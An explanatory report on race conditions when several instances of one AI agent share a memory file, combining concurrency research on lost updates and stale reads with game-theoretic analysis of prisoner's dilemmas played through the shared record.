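# Race conditions in shared memory and simultaneous moves between AI agent instances

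## Moves, observation and races in a shared record

A race condition arises when the result of a computation depends on the timing of events that nobody controls. Engineers have used the term since the 1950s, first for electrical circuits and later for programs that run at the same time and work on the same data. It now also applies to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out long tasks in many steps. Developers often run several copies of one model at once and give them a shared store of notes, which the copies read and change at uncoordinated times. If the copies can also gain or lose from one another's choices, timing determines whether one copy can respond to what another has done or whether both choose without knowing what the other chose. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, then applies as well.

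An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context (the text in front of it) and its own choices. Two instances of one model have the same training, but neither can read the other's context, so they can only exchange information through something outside both. Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, contrast a pool of memory that all agents use with separate memories that the agents synchronize selectively. A common pool makes knowledge easy to reuse, but without coordination, agents overwrite each other's entries and read out-of-date ones. Computer hardware has long had precise rules for when one processor's write becomes visible to another. Yu and colleagues write that nobody has yet formally defined this kind of consistency for the memory of multi-agent systems.

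### A game with one shared file

Two instances, A and B, can both open the same file. Each makes one move, either to cooperate or to defect. Together, the two moves determine what each instance receives.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by defecting whether B cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0), and the same holds for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each by cooperating. This assumes that the numbers cover everything an instance cares about, which may not hold for copies of one model. If both instances wanted only the largest total, they would have no dilemma, because mutual cooperation yields 6 and every other outcome yields at most 5.

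The record is the shared file where the instances report their moves. A move is the choice that determines the payoffs, such as a call to a payment tool, and an entry such as "I cooperate" only reports that choice.

### What makes one move come second

Whether a game is sequential or simultaneous depends on what players know about each other's actions when they choose, not on when they move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two competing firms, one of which commits to a marketing campaign months before the other. If neither knows the other's plan when it decides, the firms are playing a simultaneous game. Chess would also become simultaneous if the players called out their moves while isolated from each other. Now suppose A moves at noon and writes its move in the file, and B moves at one o'clock. If B never opens the file, the game is still simultaneous.

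Game theorists draw such situations as trees. The top node is the point at which A chooses. Two branches lead from it, one for cooperation and one for defection, and each ends in a node at which B chooses. Each of B's nodes also has two branches, so the tree has four endings, each with one of the four pairs of payoffs from the table. If B has read A's move, B knows which of its two nodes it has reached and can act differently at each.

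An oval drawn around B's two nodes in the tree marks an information set. The textbook section *Representations of Games* defines this as a set of nodes that belong to one agent, offer the same actions, and look the same to that agent. B cannot tell whether A has cooperated or defected, so it must pick one action for both cases. The branches and payoffs have not changed, but B can no longer follow any plan of the form "if A cooperates, I will".

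A blind move is one that an instance chooses without having read the other instance's move. An observed move is one that the other instance has read, and can rely on, before it makes its own. When a move is observed, the instance that moves first is the leader, and the one that reads that move before choosing is the follower.

Observation gives the follower four policies where a blind player has two actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* sets them out in general form. With the present payoffs (the leader's first in each pair) they come to this:

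| | Follower always cooperates | Follower always defects | Follower imitates | Follower does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Leader defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Taking turns does not by itself produce cooperation. A follower who sees the leader's move still does better by defecting, whether the leader cooperated (5 rather than 3) or defected (1 rather than 0). The leader expects this, so it compares 0 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and defects too. David Hume described the same problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps the other, because whoever helped first could not count on help in return, and both lose their harvests.

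If a leader could be sure that the follower would imitate it, the leader would cooperate, because the imitation column gives it 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. But a selfish follower has no reason to imitate the leader after reading "cooperate".

In other games, observation is enough by itself. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both go after the stag, a hunter who goes for hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. A hunter who can't see the other's move and thinks either choice equally likely expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and may well choose the hare. If the second hunter can see the first set out for the stag, the second gets 4 by joining and only 3 by going for hare. The first hunter can predict this, so both go after the stag.

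### Twins

Unlike ordinary players, instances of one model may tend to choose the same move when given the same input. Two instances this alike are twins. Philosophers discussed this case long before anyone could copy an agent. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, tied it to a puzzle in which an agent may take or leave a visible thousand dollars, and also receives a million if and only if a predictor concludes that the agent will leave the thousand. Lewis pointed out that an obvious way to predict the choice is to put a replica of the agent in the same position and see what it does. The other prisoner is such a replica, though perhaps a poor one. Lewis added that the prediction may come before, during or after the choice, provided the choice has no effect on it, so clock time doesn't matter here either.

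Suppose B is A's twin and neither has read the other's move. If A reasons causally, it considers what its own move will bring about. That move has no effect on B's, so A assigns the same probability *q* to B's cooperating whichever move it makes. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3*q*, and defecting has one of 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. Defecting yields 1 + *q* more, whatever *q* is. Lewis defended defecting even for partners who are certain that they will decide alike.

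An evidential reasoner treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's. Let *p* be the probability that B makes the same move as A, whichever move A makes. A's expected payoff is 3*p* if it cooperates and 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 5 − 4*p*, if it defects. Cooperation is therefore better when *p* exceeds 5/7, about 0.71. This threshold depends on the payoffs. In Lewis's example, where the amounts are a thousand dollars and a million, the threshold is an average reliability of only 0.5005.

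Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, defended cooperation on related grounds and called it superrational. Superrational players reason correctly, know that the others do too, and take this shared knowledge into account. If correct reasoning leads to an answer, it leads everyone to the same one, just as two schoolchildren in different states both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Either all the players cooperate or all defect, and cooperation pays more. Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty friends. Each sent in a single move to be played against all the others, for the same payoffs as above in dollars. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so being clever and in the same position was evidently not enough to make them choose alike, as twins would. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15.

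Instances of one model may be closer, though not perfectly so. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so two instances may share a probability of cooperating without always making the same move. Hofstadter calculated that if both players cooperate with the same probability *c*, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 3*c* − *c*², which is highest, at 3, when both are certain to cooperate. Randomness also weakens the evidence that one move gives about the other. Two instances that each toss a fair coin match only half the time, well short of 5/7. Lewis noted that when players are apt to choose at random, the two ways of reasoning may both lead to defection.

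The dispute between the two camps is still open, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dilemma. Hofstadter's most useful example for a shared record is a pile of sealed envelopes on a table, containing the other players' written answers. He argued that one should still cooperate, because the reasoning that now leads to a choice has already led the others to theirs. Nobody can change the answers, but the last player has not read them, so the moves are still simultaneous in game-theoretic terms.

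Suppose B reads that A has cooperated before making its own choice. B's choice no longer gives it evidence about A's, which it already knows, so evidential reasoning favors defection by 5 to 3, just as causal reasoning does. The twins' inputs also differ, because A saw an empty record and B saw one containing A's move. If A foresees this, A defects. Two evidential reasoners could thus earn 3 each when neither sees the other's move, but only 1 each when one does. Human players can be sensitive to the same difference. *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) describes people who cooperate when they do not know the opponent's response, and links this to "quasi-magical thinking".

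Observation helps twins if the follower decides to imitate the leader before reading anything and keeps to that decision afterwards. In *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (1975), Steven Brams found a similar way out of the dilemma, in which one player leads, the other follows, and both players' choices are predictable. A leader that runs on the same model as its follower has some basis for predicting the follower's choice, because it can consider what it would do itself on reading "cooperate". The follower can only imitate, however, if the leader's move is already in the record when the follower reads it.

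### Races and atomic operations

A shared counter is the usual first example of a race condition. Two programs each add 1 to a number that starts at 0. To do this, each program reads the number, calculates the new one, and writes it back. If one program finishes before the other starts, the number ends at 2. If both read 0 before either writes, both write 1, and one addition is lost. Running either program alone won't reveal the fault. Adding logging to look for it may make it disappear, because the logging changes the timing.

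No other operation can interrupt an atomic operation or see it half done. If the machine can perform "add 1" atomically, the three steps become one, and two additions starting from 0 always give 2. Atomicity protects only what happens inside the operation. Even if a file system performs every read and every write atomically, an instance still does its thinking between the two, and another instance can act during that time.

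In the game with the shared file, a race is a run in which both instances move blind because of timing, even though they share a record. Typically both read the file before either has written to it. The designer meant B to have two separate nodes, but B again can't tell them apart, so they are back inside one oval. Something similar used to happen on the chat network IRC, where whoever opened a channel became its operator. If two users on different servers opened a channel of the same name at the same moment, each server made its own user the operator, because neither server had yet received the other's update.

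### Three conditions for an observed move

The order of the entries in a file does not prove that anyone observed anything. A's entry may stand above B's, with an earlier time beside it, after a run in which both moved blind. For A's move to be an observed move, three conditions have to hold:

1. The follower reads the record before it chooses. Reading before writing is not enough, because an instance can make up its mind early in a long stretch of reasoning, open the file afterwards, and write down what it had already decided.
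2. What the follower reads is current. Some systems keep several copies of a record, and one copy can lag behind another. A follower that reads an old, empty version is in the same position as one that never looked.
3. The leader can no longer change the move. If A can announce cooperation, wait for B to imitate it and then defect, A collects 5 and B gets 0. Permissions matter here: a blog post from SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, lists among the open questions for agent memory whether access should be read-only, append-only (new entries allowed, old ones fixed) or read-write. Yet a permanent entry binds A only if the move is fixed along with it. Where A can still act against its own entry, the entry is what game theorists call cheap talk, a promise that nothing enforces.

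## Two instances check an empty record before either writes

A designer who wants one instance to follow the other might tell both A and B to open the file, respond to the other's move if it is there, and otherwise choose a move, make it and write it down. A opens the file at 12:00:00, finds nothing, and starts to reason about the game. B opens it ten seconds later, also finds nothing, and starts much the same reasoning. A cooperates and writes its entry at 12:00:30, and B does the same at 12:00:40. Both followed the instruction and read the file before choosing, but neither saw the other's move.

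Programmers call this pattern check-then-act. A program checks a condition and then acts as if it still held, although something may have changed in between. Security researchers call the fault time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. In the standard example, a privileged Unix program checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. If the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file between the two steps, the program overwrites the passwords.

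### Six orderings

In this race, each instance reads once and then writes once, so the four events can occur in only six orders. In the table below, each instance saves the whole file as it last read it, with its own line added.

| | Order of events | A finds | B finds | Lines left in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | nothing | A's move | A's and B's |
| 2 | A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | nothing | nothing | B's only |
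| 3 | A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | nothing | nothing | A's only |
| 4 | B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | nothing | nothing | B's only |
| 5 | B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | nothing | nothing | A's only |
| 6 | B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | B's move | nothing | B's and A's |

In orderings 1 and 6, one instance finishes before the other starts, so the game has a leader and a follower. In the other four, both instances read an empty file, and each moves without seeing the other's move. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), a paper on software that manages shared state for agents, defines a race in nearly the same way. Two agents read the same version of an entry, and both write based on it without reading again after the first write.

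The chance of a race depends on when the instances start and how long they think, so it isn't necessarily two thirds just because four of the six orderings produce a race. A and B will rarely race if A runs on Monday and B on Tuesday, but they almost always will if a coordinating program launches both in the same second. The chance is two thirds in the special case where each instance picks two random moments in the same period, reads at the earlier and writes at the later. If that period is ten minutes, the average time between an instance's read and its write is 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

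### How thinking time sets the risk

A more useful figure comes from a simple model in which each instance independently opens the file within a period *T*, with every moment equally likely. Each then has a read-to-write window of length *w*, which lasts until its entry is in the file, even if it has made its move slightly earlier. The instances race if they open the file less than *w* apart.

The chance of this can be read off a square with sides of length *T*, with A's starting time along one side and B's along the other. The points at which the two starts lie at least *w* apart form two right-angled triangles in opposite corners, one for A going first and one for B. Each triangle has two sides of length *T* − *w*, so together they cover an area of (*T* − *w*)². Dividing by *T*² gives the chance that no race occurs, and the chance of a race is therefore

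1 − (1 − *w*/*T*)².

If *w* is 30 seconds and *T* is ten minutes, *w*/*T* is 0.05 and the chance is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Other windows within the same ten minutes give very different results:

| Time between reading and writing | Chance of a race |
|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | about 1 in 60,000 |
| 1 second | 0.33% |
| 30 seconds | 9.75% |
| 2 minutes | 36% |
| 5 minutes | 75% |

An ordinary program may need only a few milliseconds between reading a file and writing to it. A language model takes longer because it reasons in between, generating that reasoning piece by piece as text. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that a model's reasoning takes seconds to minutes, while a simple tool call takes milliseconds. Khan's S-Bus paper gives a median model response time of 131 seconds, which would make the chance of a race 39% in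 the ten-minute example.

If only one instance writes quickly, the risk of a race falls by about half. If A takes *w*₁ to write after opening the file and B takes *w*₂, the chance of a race is 1 − ½(1 − *w*₁/*T*)² − ½(1 − *w*₂/*T*)². When A writes almost instantly and B takes 30 seconds, the chance is still 4.9%, because B can open the file just before A does. The risk also adds up over repeated games. At 9.75% per game, the chance of at least one race exceeds one half by the seventh game.

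Assuming that instances start at independent times understates the risk of a race. Developers often launch several instances at once, and those with the same task are likely to open the file at about the same point in their work. If two instances open it within 20 seconds of each other and each thinks for 30 seconds before writing, a race is certain.

A short delay between reading and writing offers little protection when other programs write often enough. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), simulated agents waited at most 0.3 seconds between reading a database and changing it, while up to sixteen other programs each made 20 changes a second. At least one of those changes fell within the delay in 0% to 79% of attempts, depending on the settings.

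One precaution is to check the record again just before writing. When other programs made changes at random times, this second check kept harmful writes to at most 0.2% of attempts. But when Zheng and colleagues forced a change between the second check and the write, 45.5% of writes did harm, the same share as with no second check. In the game, the second check must also come before the move, and it helps only if the instance is willing to reconsider when it finds something.

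### What a later reader finds

When two instances race to save the whole file, only one line is left. B started with an empty copy, so when B saves that copy with its own line added, it overwrites A's line. This is a lost update, the same fault that makes a shared counter lose an addition. No error message appears because each write succeeded.

Someone who opens the file later sees a single line, "B cooperates", and would naturally conclude that B moved first and A has yet to respond. A may conclude the same if it returns to the file without its earlier context, and may then move a second time, believing it is the follower. If A defected the first time, the file has no record of it.

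If each instance appended a line instead of rewriting the file, both entries would be saved. A reader still couldn't detect the race from the order of the lines, because orderings 1, 2 and 4 would all put A's line above B's.

Lost updates are easy to produce with real agents. When four agents wrote to one shared entry in the S-Bus tests, Khan found silent overwriting in all 20 trials. The agent platform Letta lets several agents share a block of memory. According to *Shared memory*, a page of Letta's documentation, adding text is safe when several agents write at once, a targeted edit fails if its target has changed, and a full rewrite replaces whatever was written before it. For a second study, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) attached four agents to one such block and asked them all at once to read a plan and append their next step. Over six rounds,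 18 of the 24 additions were lost. This is consistent with all four agents doing full rewrites at the same time, which would leave one addition per round.

Khan also reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. In May 2026 a user reported that deer-flow's task list was visible while the agents worked but disappeared when they finished. A later step had passed on an empty value for the list. Deer-flow runs on the agent framework LangGraph, which by default replaces an old value with the new one, so the empty value erased the tasks. The steps ran in their intended order, so this was a lost update without a race. A rule for merging the two values fixed the problem, but it then conflicted with another component that had declared the same list in an incompatible way.

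LangGraph stops with an error when two steps running in parallel write to the same entry. Khan found mentions of this error in the repositories of 34 outside projects. These mentions show that such collisions happen in practice, but not how often, and the count misses silent overwrites because they produce no error message.

### Are coordination failures really concurrency failures?

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures that developers put down to poor coordination between agents are concurrency faults of this kind. They describe four hazards:

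- **Stale read.** One agent reads a code module and spends a long time writing a program that calls one of its functions. Meanwhile another agent renames the function. Each has done its own task correctly, but the program no longer runs.
- **Lost update.** Two agents edit different functions in the same file, starting from the same version. The later save erases the earlier agent's work.
- **Stale correction.** One agent sends a plan to the others and a second agent corrects it, but a third has started on the original before the correction arrives.
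- **Action-message desynchronization.** In a game world such as Minecraft, an agent acts on a message about a state of affairs that another agent's action has already undone.

A race on an empty file combines the first two hazards. The other two hazards show that sending messages instead of sharing a file does not avoid the problem, because one agent still writes to a mailbox that another reads late.

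For evidence, the paper mostly reinterprets other researchers' results. One of its better examples is a coding system called CAID. Agents that worked on separate copies and merged them at the end scored 63.3%, while agents that shared one workspace without protection scored 55.5%, slightly below a single agent's 57.2%. In the game, though, separate copies would stop agents from seeing each other's moves, so this approach wouldn't suit a designer who wants agents to take turns.

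Yang and colleagues also trace "inter-agent misalignment", which made up 36.9% of the failures in a public collection of multi-agent runs known as MAST, to stale reads and inconsistent state, but this example is weaker. Khan converted 600 runs from that collection into lists of reads and writes, searched them for agents that had acted on an outdated read, and found none. Few of the runs contained an entry that one agent could read while another changed it. Khan's search covered tool calls and would have missed a correction that arrived late by message, so it does not refute the paper. But it suggests that the diagnosis fits systems with a shared, rewritable record much better than multi-agent systems in general.

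Yang and colleagues also answer four objections, one of which is that capable models will settle conflicts by talking to each other. They argue that as the number of agents grows, conflict becomes almost certain however good the model is, and that negotiation uses expensive computation. The timing model supports the claim about the number of agents. If ten instances start at random times within ten minutes and each thinks for 30 seconds, the chance that at least two of their windows overlap is 99.7%. A better model cannot read an entry that does not exist yet, though it may reason better about why the file is empty.

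Yang and colleagues argue that copies of a record can agree and still be wrong. They disagree with others who think it is enough to have eventual consistency, where copies may differ for a while as long as they end up the same. In the game, two copies can merge into one file that contains both entries, even though each instance moved without seeing the other's move. Yang and colleagues also disagree with those who think software engineers' existing tools, such as code branches and automated tests, already cover the problem. They consider these tools a good start, but say that agents still need purpose-built ways to isolate, check and undo their work.

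The paper responds to the remaining objection, that database engineers solved all this long ago with locks and transactions, mainly by pointing to the time these methods can waste. If an instance holds a lock while it thinks, the others can wait for minutes, and a check at the end can force an instance to discard minutes of reasoning. Khan's second study measures this lost time.

### How often reads go stale, and what prevention costs

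Khan calls it a stale generation when an agent reads an entry, another agent changes it, and the first agent then writes based on the old value. In each of the four racing orderings, only the instance that writes second does this, because the other instance's reading was still accurate when it wrote. Counting stale generations therefore detects every race on an empty file but only half of the blind moves.

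Khan ran 100 sessions on each of three workloads with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and later repeated them with and without protection. The protection was either a lock or a check at the moment of writing, which rejects the write if anyone has since changed what the agent read.

| Workload | Stale, unprotected | Stale, unprotected (repeat) | Stale, with lock | Stale, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-execute | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
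| Triage | 35% | 33% | 0% | 3% |
| Edit-review | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Khan designed edit-review and plan-execute to produce the two extremes. In edit-review, an editor and a reviewer must both read a document before either changes it, which guarantees a stale generation. In plan-execute, a planner writes before an executor reads, so there is almost no opportunity for one. The instructions thus make the agents play a simultaneous game in edit-review and a sequential game in plan-execute. The models' behavior substantially affected the result only in triage, where three agents handle a support ticket in overlapping stages. None of the three rates is an estimate for systems in everyday use.

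Khan also built six scenarios modeled on published examples for agent developers. In five of them, the agents had no shared entry to overwrite, and none of the 500 sessions contained a stale generation. In the sixth, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, and 90 of the 100 sessions contained one.

A stale read does harm only if the current value would have led to a different choice. To test this, Khan reran agents, changing only the value they had read. In every case taken from the three workloads, an agent had found nothing in a place where another agent then wrote. Given the missing text, the reviewer changed its decision in all 43 cases, the engineer in 18 of 33, and the editor in none of 100. Similarly, in the game, a race doesn't change the move of an instance that defects whatever it reads, but it may change the move of one that would have imitated a cooperating leader.

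Prevention cost less than Yang and colleagues' warning suggests. Locking made little difference to the cost of edit-review and plan-execute, but on triage it raised the cost per session by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The check at the moment of writing added about 8% to the tokens (the units of text that developers pay for) on plan-execute and had no clear effect on the other two. It missed 3% of triage sessions because it skipped agents that read something and passed on a decision without writing. On edit-review, however, both remedies discarded the reviewer's write in every session, so part of the saving there came from work that never reached the document.

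If a rejected agent does try again, it should need about one extra response from the model per rejection, as in Khan's tests where agents were made to compete harder for the same entries. In the game, the second writer would use that response to read the first one's move and think again, provided it has not already made its own, so the two would move in sequence instead of simultaneously. With the 30-second window and the ten-minute period, one of the two instances would have to do this in 9.75% of games, adding about 5% to the pair's total thinking time.

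*CoAgent* (2026) describes a way to save some of that repeated work. Agents work without waiting for each other, and the system notifies an agent when something it has relied on changes, so that it can repair only the affected steps. On ten workloads with many conflicts, this ran 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another and used 1.15 times as many tokens. In 5% of trials, a notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered to it. In the game, a notice helps an instance only if it arrives before the instance makes a move it cannot take back.

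### Thinking before reading

The risk also falls if the model does its thinking outside the window between the check and the write. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied single agents whose surroundings might change between tool calls. From an existing test, they took 66 banking, travel and office tasks, such as reading a calendar and then acting on what it shows. In 56 of the tasks, a later step relied on an earlier check that could go out of date. They called the collection TOCTOU-Bench and tried three defenses on it.

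Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans lowered the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught only 25% of the vulnerable cases in the test's own solutions and 14% in the model's plans. The third defense fused two tool calls into one so that the model no longer generated text between them, which cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With all three defenses in place, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%. These percentages measure how often runs were vulnerable to a badly timed change, not how often such a change would occur.

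An instance can fuse the read and the write if it settles on a complete policy before opening the file, such as "cooperate if the file is empty, otherwise copy the other's move". A single tool call can then read the file, make the move and write the entry, because the model doesn't need to think about what it has read. The same commitment to imitate lets twins cooperate when they move in turn, and here it also shortens the window for a race. With a gap of 0.07 seconds, the chance of a race in the ten-minute example drops from 9.75% to about 0.02%. To remove the remaining risk, the instances need a lock or a conditional write, so that neither can act between the other's read and write.

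## What an instance should conclude from an empty record

Suppose instance A opens the shared file before making its move and finds it empty. A may be the leader, in which case B will read A's entry before choosing. But B may also have opened the empty file a few seconds earlier and already be choosing its move. A can't tell these situations apart, so a game tree would put them in the same information set. A's best move may still differ between them, because A's move can influence B's only if B reads it before choosing.

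### The chance of a race

A can't tell which situation it is in, but it can work out the chance that it is in a race. Suppose that 10 of every 100 runs are races, and that in the other 90 one instance writes before the other reads. The 10 races produce two empty reads each, for a total of 20. The other 90 runs produce one each, by the instance that writes first. So 20 of the 110 empty reads occur in races, and an instance that finds the file empty has about an 18% chance of being in one.

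More generally, let *r* be the share of runs that are races, and suppose that A is equally likely to come first or second in the rest. A then finds the file empty in every race and in half of the other runs, which together make up (1 + *r*)/2 of all runs. Dividing *r* by this gives the chance *p* that A is in a race, given that it has found the file empty:

*p* = 2*r*/(1 + *r*).

This formula and the cooperation thresholds that follow from it were derived for this report, not taken from the literature. When races are rare, *p* is almost twice *r*, because a race produces two empty reads while an orderly run produces only one. An instance that used *r*, the overall share of races, would underestimate its risk of being in a race.

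The answer changes if one instance usually starts first. If A comes first in a share *f* of the orderly runs, *p* is *r*/(*r* + (1 − *r*)*f*). With races in 10% of all runs, an instance that goes first in 90% of orderly runs has only an 11% chance of being in a race when it finds the file empty. For an instance that goes first in 10% of orderly runs, the chance is 53%. That instance would usually find an entry, so when the file is empty, the most likely reason is that the other instance has started but not yet written its entry.

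All this assumes that B will run at some point and that A is reading the current version of the file. If B has crashed or A's copy is out of date, A may see an empty file for reasons the formula leaves out.

### Cooperating on an empty read

In the prisoner's dilemma with the shared file (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other), what A should do after finding the file empty depends partly on what B would do as a follower. A similar problem comes up in security, where a defender may not know whether an attacker can observe how it allocates its guards. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proposes modeling this as one larger game that includes the uncertainty, but leaves open whether the defender should play an equilibrium of that game. It is simpler to take the follower's policy as given and calculate A's best move against it.

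Suppose that B, as a follower, would copy whatever move it reads. Suppose also that A reasons causally and expects a blind B to cooperate with probability *c*. If A cooperates, it gets 3 from a follower and an average of 3*c* from a blind B. If A defects, it gets 1 from a follower, which copies the defection, and an average of 1 + 4*c* from a blind B. Weighting these by the chances of the two situations gives

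- 3(1 − *p*) + 3*pc* for cooperating, and
- (1 − *p*) + *p*(1 + 4*c*), or 1 + 4*pc*, for defecting.

Cooperating is better when *p* is below 2/(3 + *c*). This limit is 2/3 if A is sure a blind B would defect and 1/2 if A is sure it would cooperate. Equivalently, A should cooperate if races make up less than 1/(2 + *c*) of all runs, a limit between a third and a half. A higher *c* lowers both limits, because defecting gains A 2 against a blind cooperator but only 1 against a blind defector.

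*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about *c*. In its experiments, nine language models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When the instructions didn't mention how similar the players were, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. An instance with no other information should therefore expect *c* to be close to 0, though it might expect a higher value if B is also blind and hopes to be copied.

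Now suppose B, as a follower, would defect whatever it reads, as a selfish follower does. A causal reasoner should then defect at any value of *p*, since its move influences nobody. But an evidential reasoner may have reason to cooperate. If A is certain that a blind twin would make the same move, cooperating gives A 3 in a race and 0 otherwise, or 3*p* on average, while defecting gives it 1 in either case. A should cooperate only if *p* is above 1/3, which means races make up more than a fifth of all runs.

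Races therefore discourage A from cooperating when the follower copies, but encourage A to cooperate when the follower defects. A cooperates with a copying follower in order to be copied, which is impossible in a race. A cooperates with a defecting follower only in the hope of being in a race, where its twin will have reasoned as it did. The table gives A's average payoff from cooperating in each case, with *c* set to 0 for the causal reasoner. A's payoff from defecting is always exactly 1.

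| Races among all runs | Chance of a race, given an empty read | Causal reasoner, copying follower | Evidential reasoner, defecting follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 2.71 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 18% | 2.45 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 33% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 39% | 56% | 1.32 | 1.68 |
| 50% | 67% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 86% | 0.43 | 2.57 |

Races reach a fifth of all runs when each instance thinks for about 63 seconds, if both open the file at random times within ten minutes, as in the timing model. Two evidential twins that need 30 seconds would defect on an empty read, while two that need 131 seconds, the median response time in Khan's S-Bus tests, would cooperate. The slower pair does better here because the two instances are less likely to see each other's moves.

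### How closely blind twins match

The evidential reasoner in this calculation was certain that the twins' choices would match. A race brings twins closer to that certainty because it removes the main difference between a leader and a follower. Both run on the same model, have the same instructions, and have read the same empty file. They still differ in things like name, time of day, and earlier work.

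As the chance of a match falls, the share of runs that must be races for cooperation to be worthwhile rises quickly. Suppose a blind twin makes the same move as A with probability *m*, whichever move A makes. If a follower would defect, A does better by cooperating only when *p*(7*m* − 4) is greater than 1. If a match is certain, races must make up more than 20% of runs, as before. The threshold rises to 28% when *m* is 90%, and to 45% when *m* is 80%. When *m* is 5/7, the threshold for twins in the simultaneous game, cooperating is no better than defecting even if every run is a race.

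An imperfect match does less damage when the follower copies, so an evidential reasoner should cooperate whenever *p*(1 − *m*) is below 2/7. Even if its twin matched only half the time, it should cooperate as long as races make up less than 40% of runs.

One source of mismatch is the randomness with which models pick their words. Developers control it with a setting called temperature, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most likely word. Even then, identical requests often get different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way computers round numbers. If a computer adds 0.1 to a number with twenty zeros and then subtracts the large number, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts the large number from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how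 many requests it is handling together, so other people's traffic can slightly alter the calculation behind an instance's answer. When two words are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the texts then diverge.

*Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) describes a Thinking Machines test in which 1,000 identical requests to one model at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. The answers first diverged around the 103rd token. After the engineers made the order of additions in the model's calculations constant, all 1,000 answers were identical. Instances can word their answers differently and still choose the same move, and an instance that states its move in a few words has fewer chances to diverge than one that first reasons for several pages.

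Developers can also make the randomness repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of SGLang, a program for running language models, that accepts a seed with each request to fix the random choices. Two requests with the same text and seed then get the same answer at any temperature. The change slowed the program by about a third on average. To use this for twin instances, a developer would also have to remove names, times and other differences from their inputs.

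*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that show how much such differences matter. People and 16 language models answered open questions, such as naming a city. When matching answers earned a reward, two copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time and two people 31%. When only different answers earned a reward, the copies agreed 27% of the time and people 4%. Agreement fell when the researchers raised the temperature, gave the copies different personas, or paired different models. These figures aren't estimates of *m*, since there are far more cities than moves in a prisoner's dilemma. But the effect of personas suggests that instances with different roles, such as planner and reviewer, may also agree less often.

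Kundu and colleagues count two instances as exact copies only if they run the same underlying model at the same numerical precision, with the same surrounding software and the same instructions. Two instances launched by one program could meet this standard when they start, but they stop being exact copies once their contexts fill with different work.

### Choosing before opening the file

An instance can also decide what to do before it opens the file, when it doesn't yet know whether it will find an entry. Suppose both instances adopt the policy of cooperating if the file is empty and defecting if it contains a move. In a race both cooperate, and each gets 3. In an orderly run the leader gets 0 and the follower 5, an average of 2.5. Over all runs each instance averages

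3*r* + 2.5(1 − *r*), or 2.5 + 0.5*r*.

If both always defect, they average 1, so the policy is better no matter how rare races are. But an evidential reasoner that decides after seeing the empty file should cooperate only if more than a fifth of runs are races.

Both calculations are correct, but they start from different information. With races in 10% of runs, an instance that hasn't checked the file yet has a 10% chance of getting 3, a 45% chance of leading and getting 0, and a 45% chance of following and getting 5, for an average of 2.55. Once it finds the file empty, it knows it won't be the follower who gets 5. Cooperating is now worth only 0.55 on average, and defecting is worth 1. An instance that reconsiders at this point will abandon a policy it had good reason to adopt, and if its twin does the same, both end up with 1.

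The comparison also assumes that one decision settles the policy for both instances. This is true for a developer who writes one set of instructions for both, or for an evidential reasoner who is certain that its twin will choose the same policy. A causal reasoner would take the other's policy as given. Against an instance that cooperates on an empty read and defects otherwise, always defecting averages 3 + 2*r*, which is more than the 2.5 + 0.5*r* from following the same policy. Two causal reasoners who chose separately would therefore not settle on this policy, even in advance.

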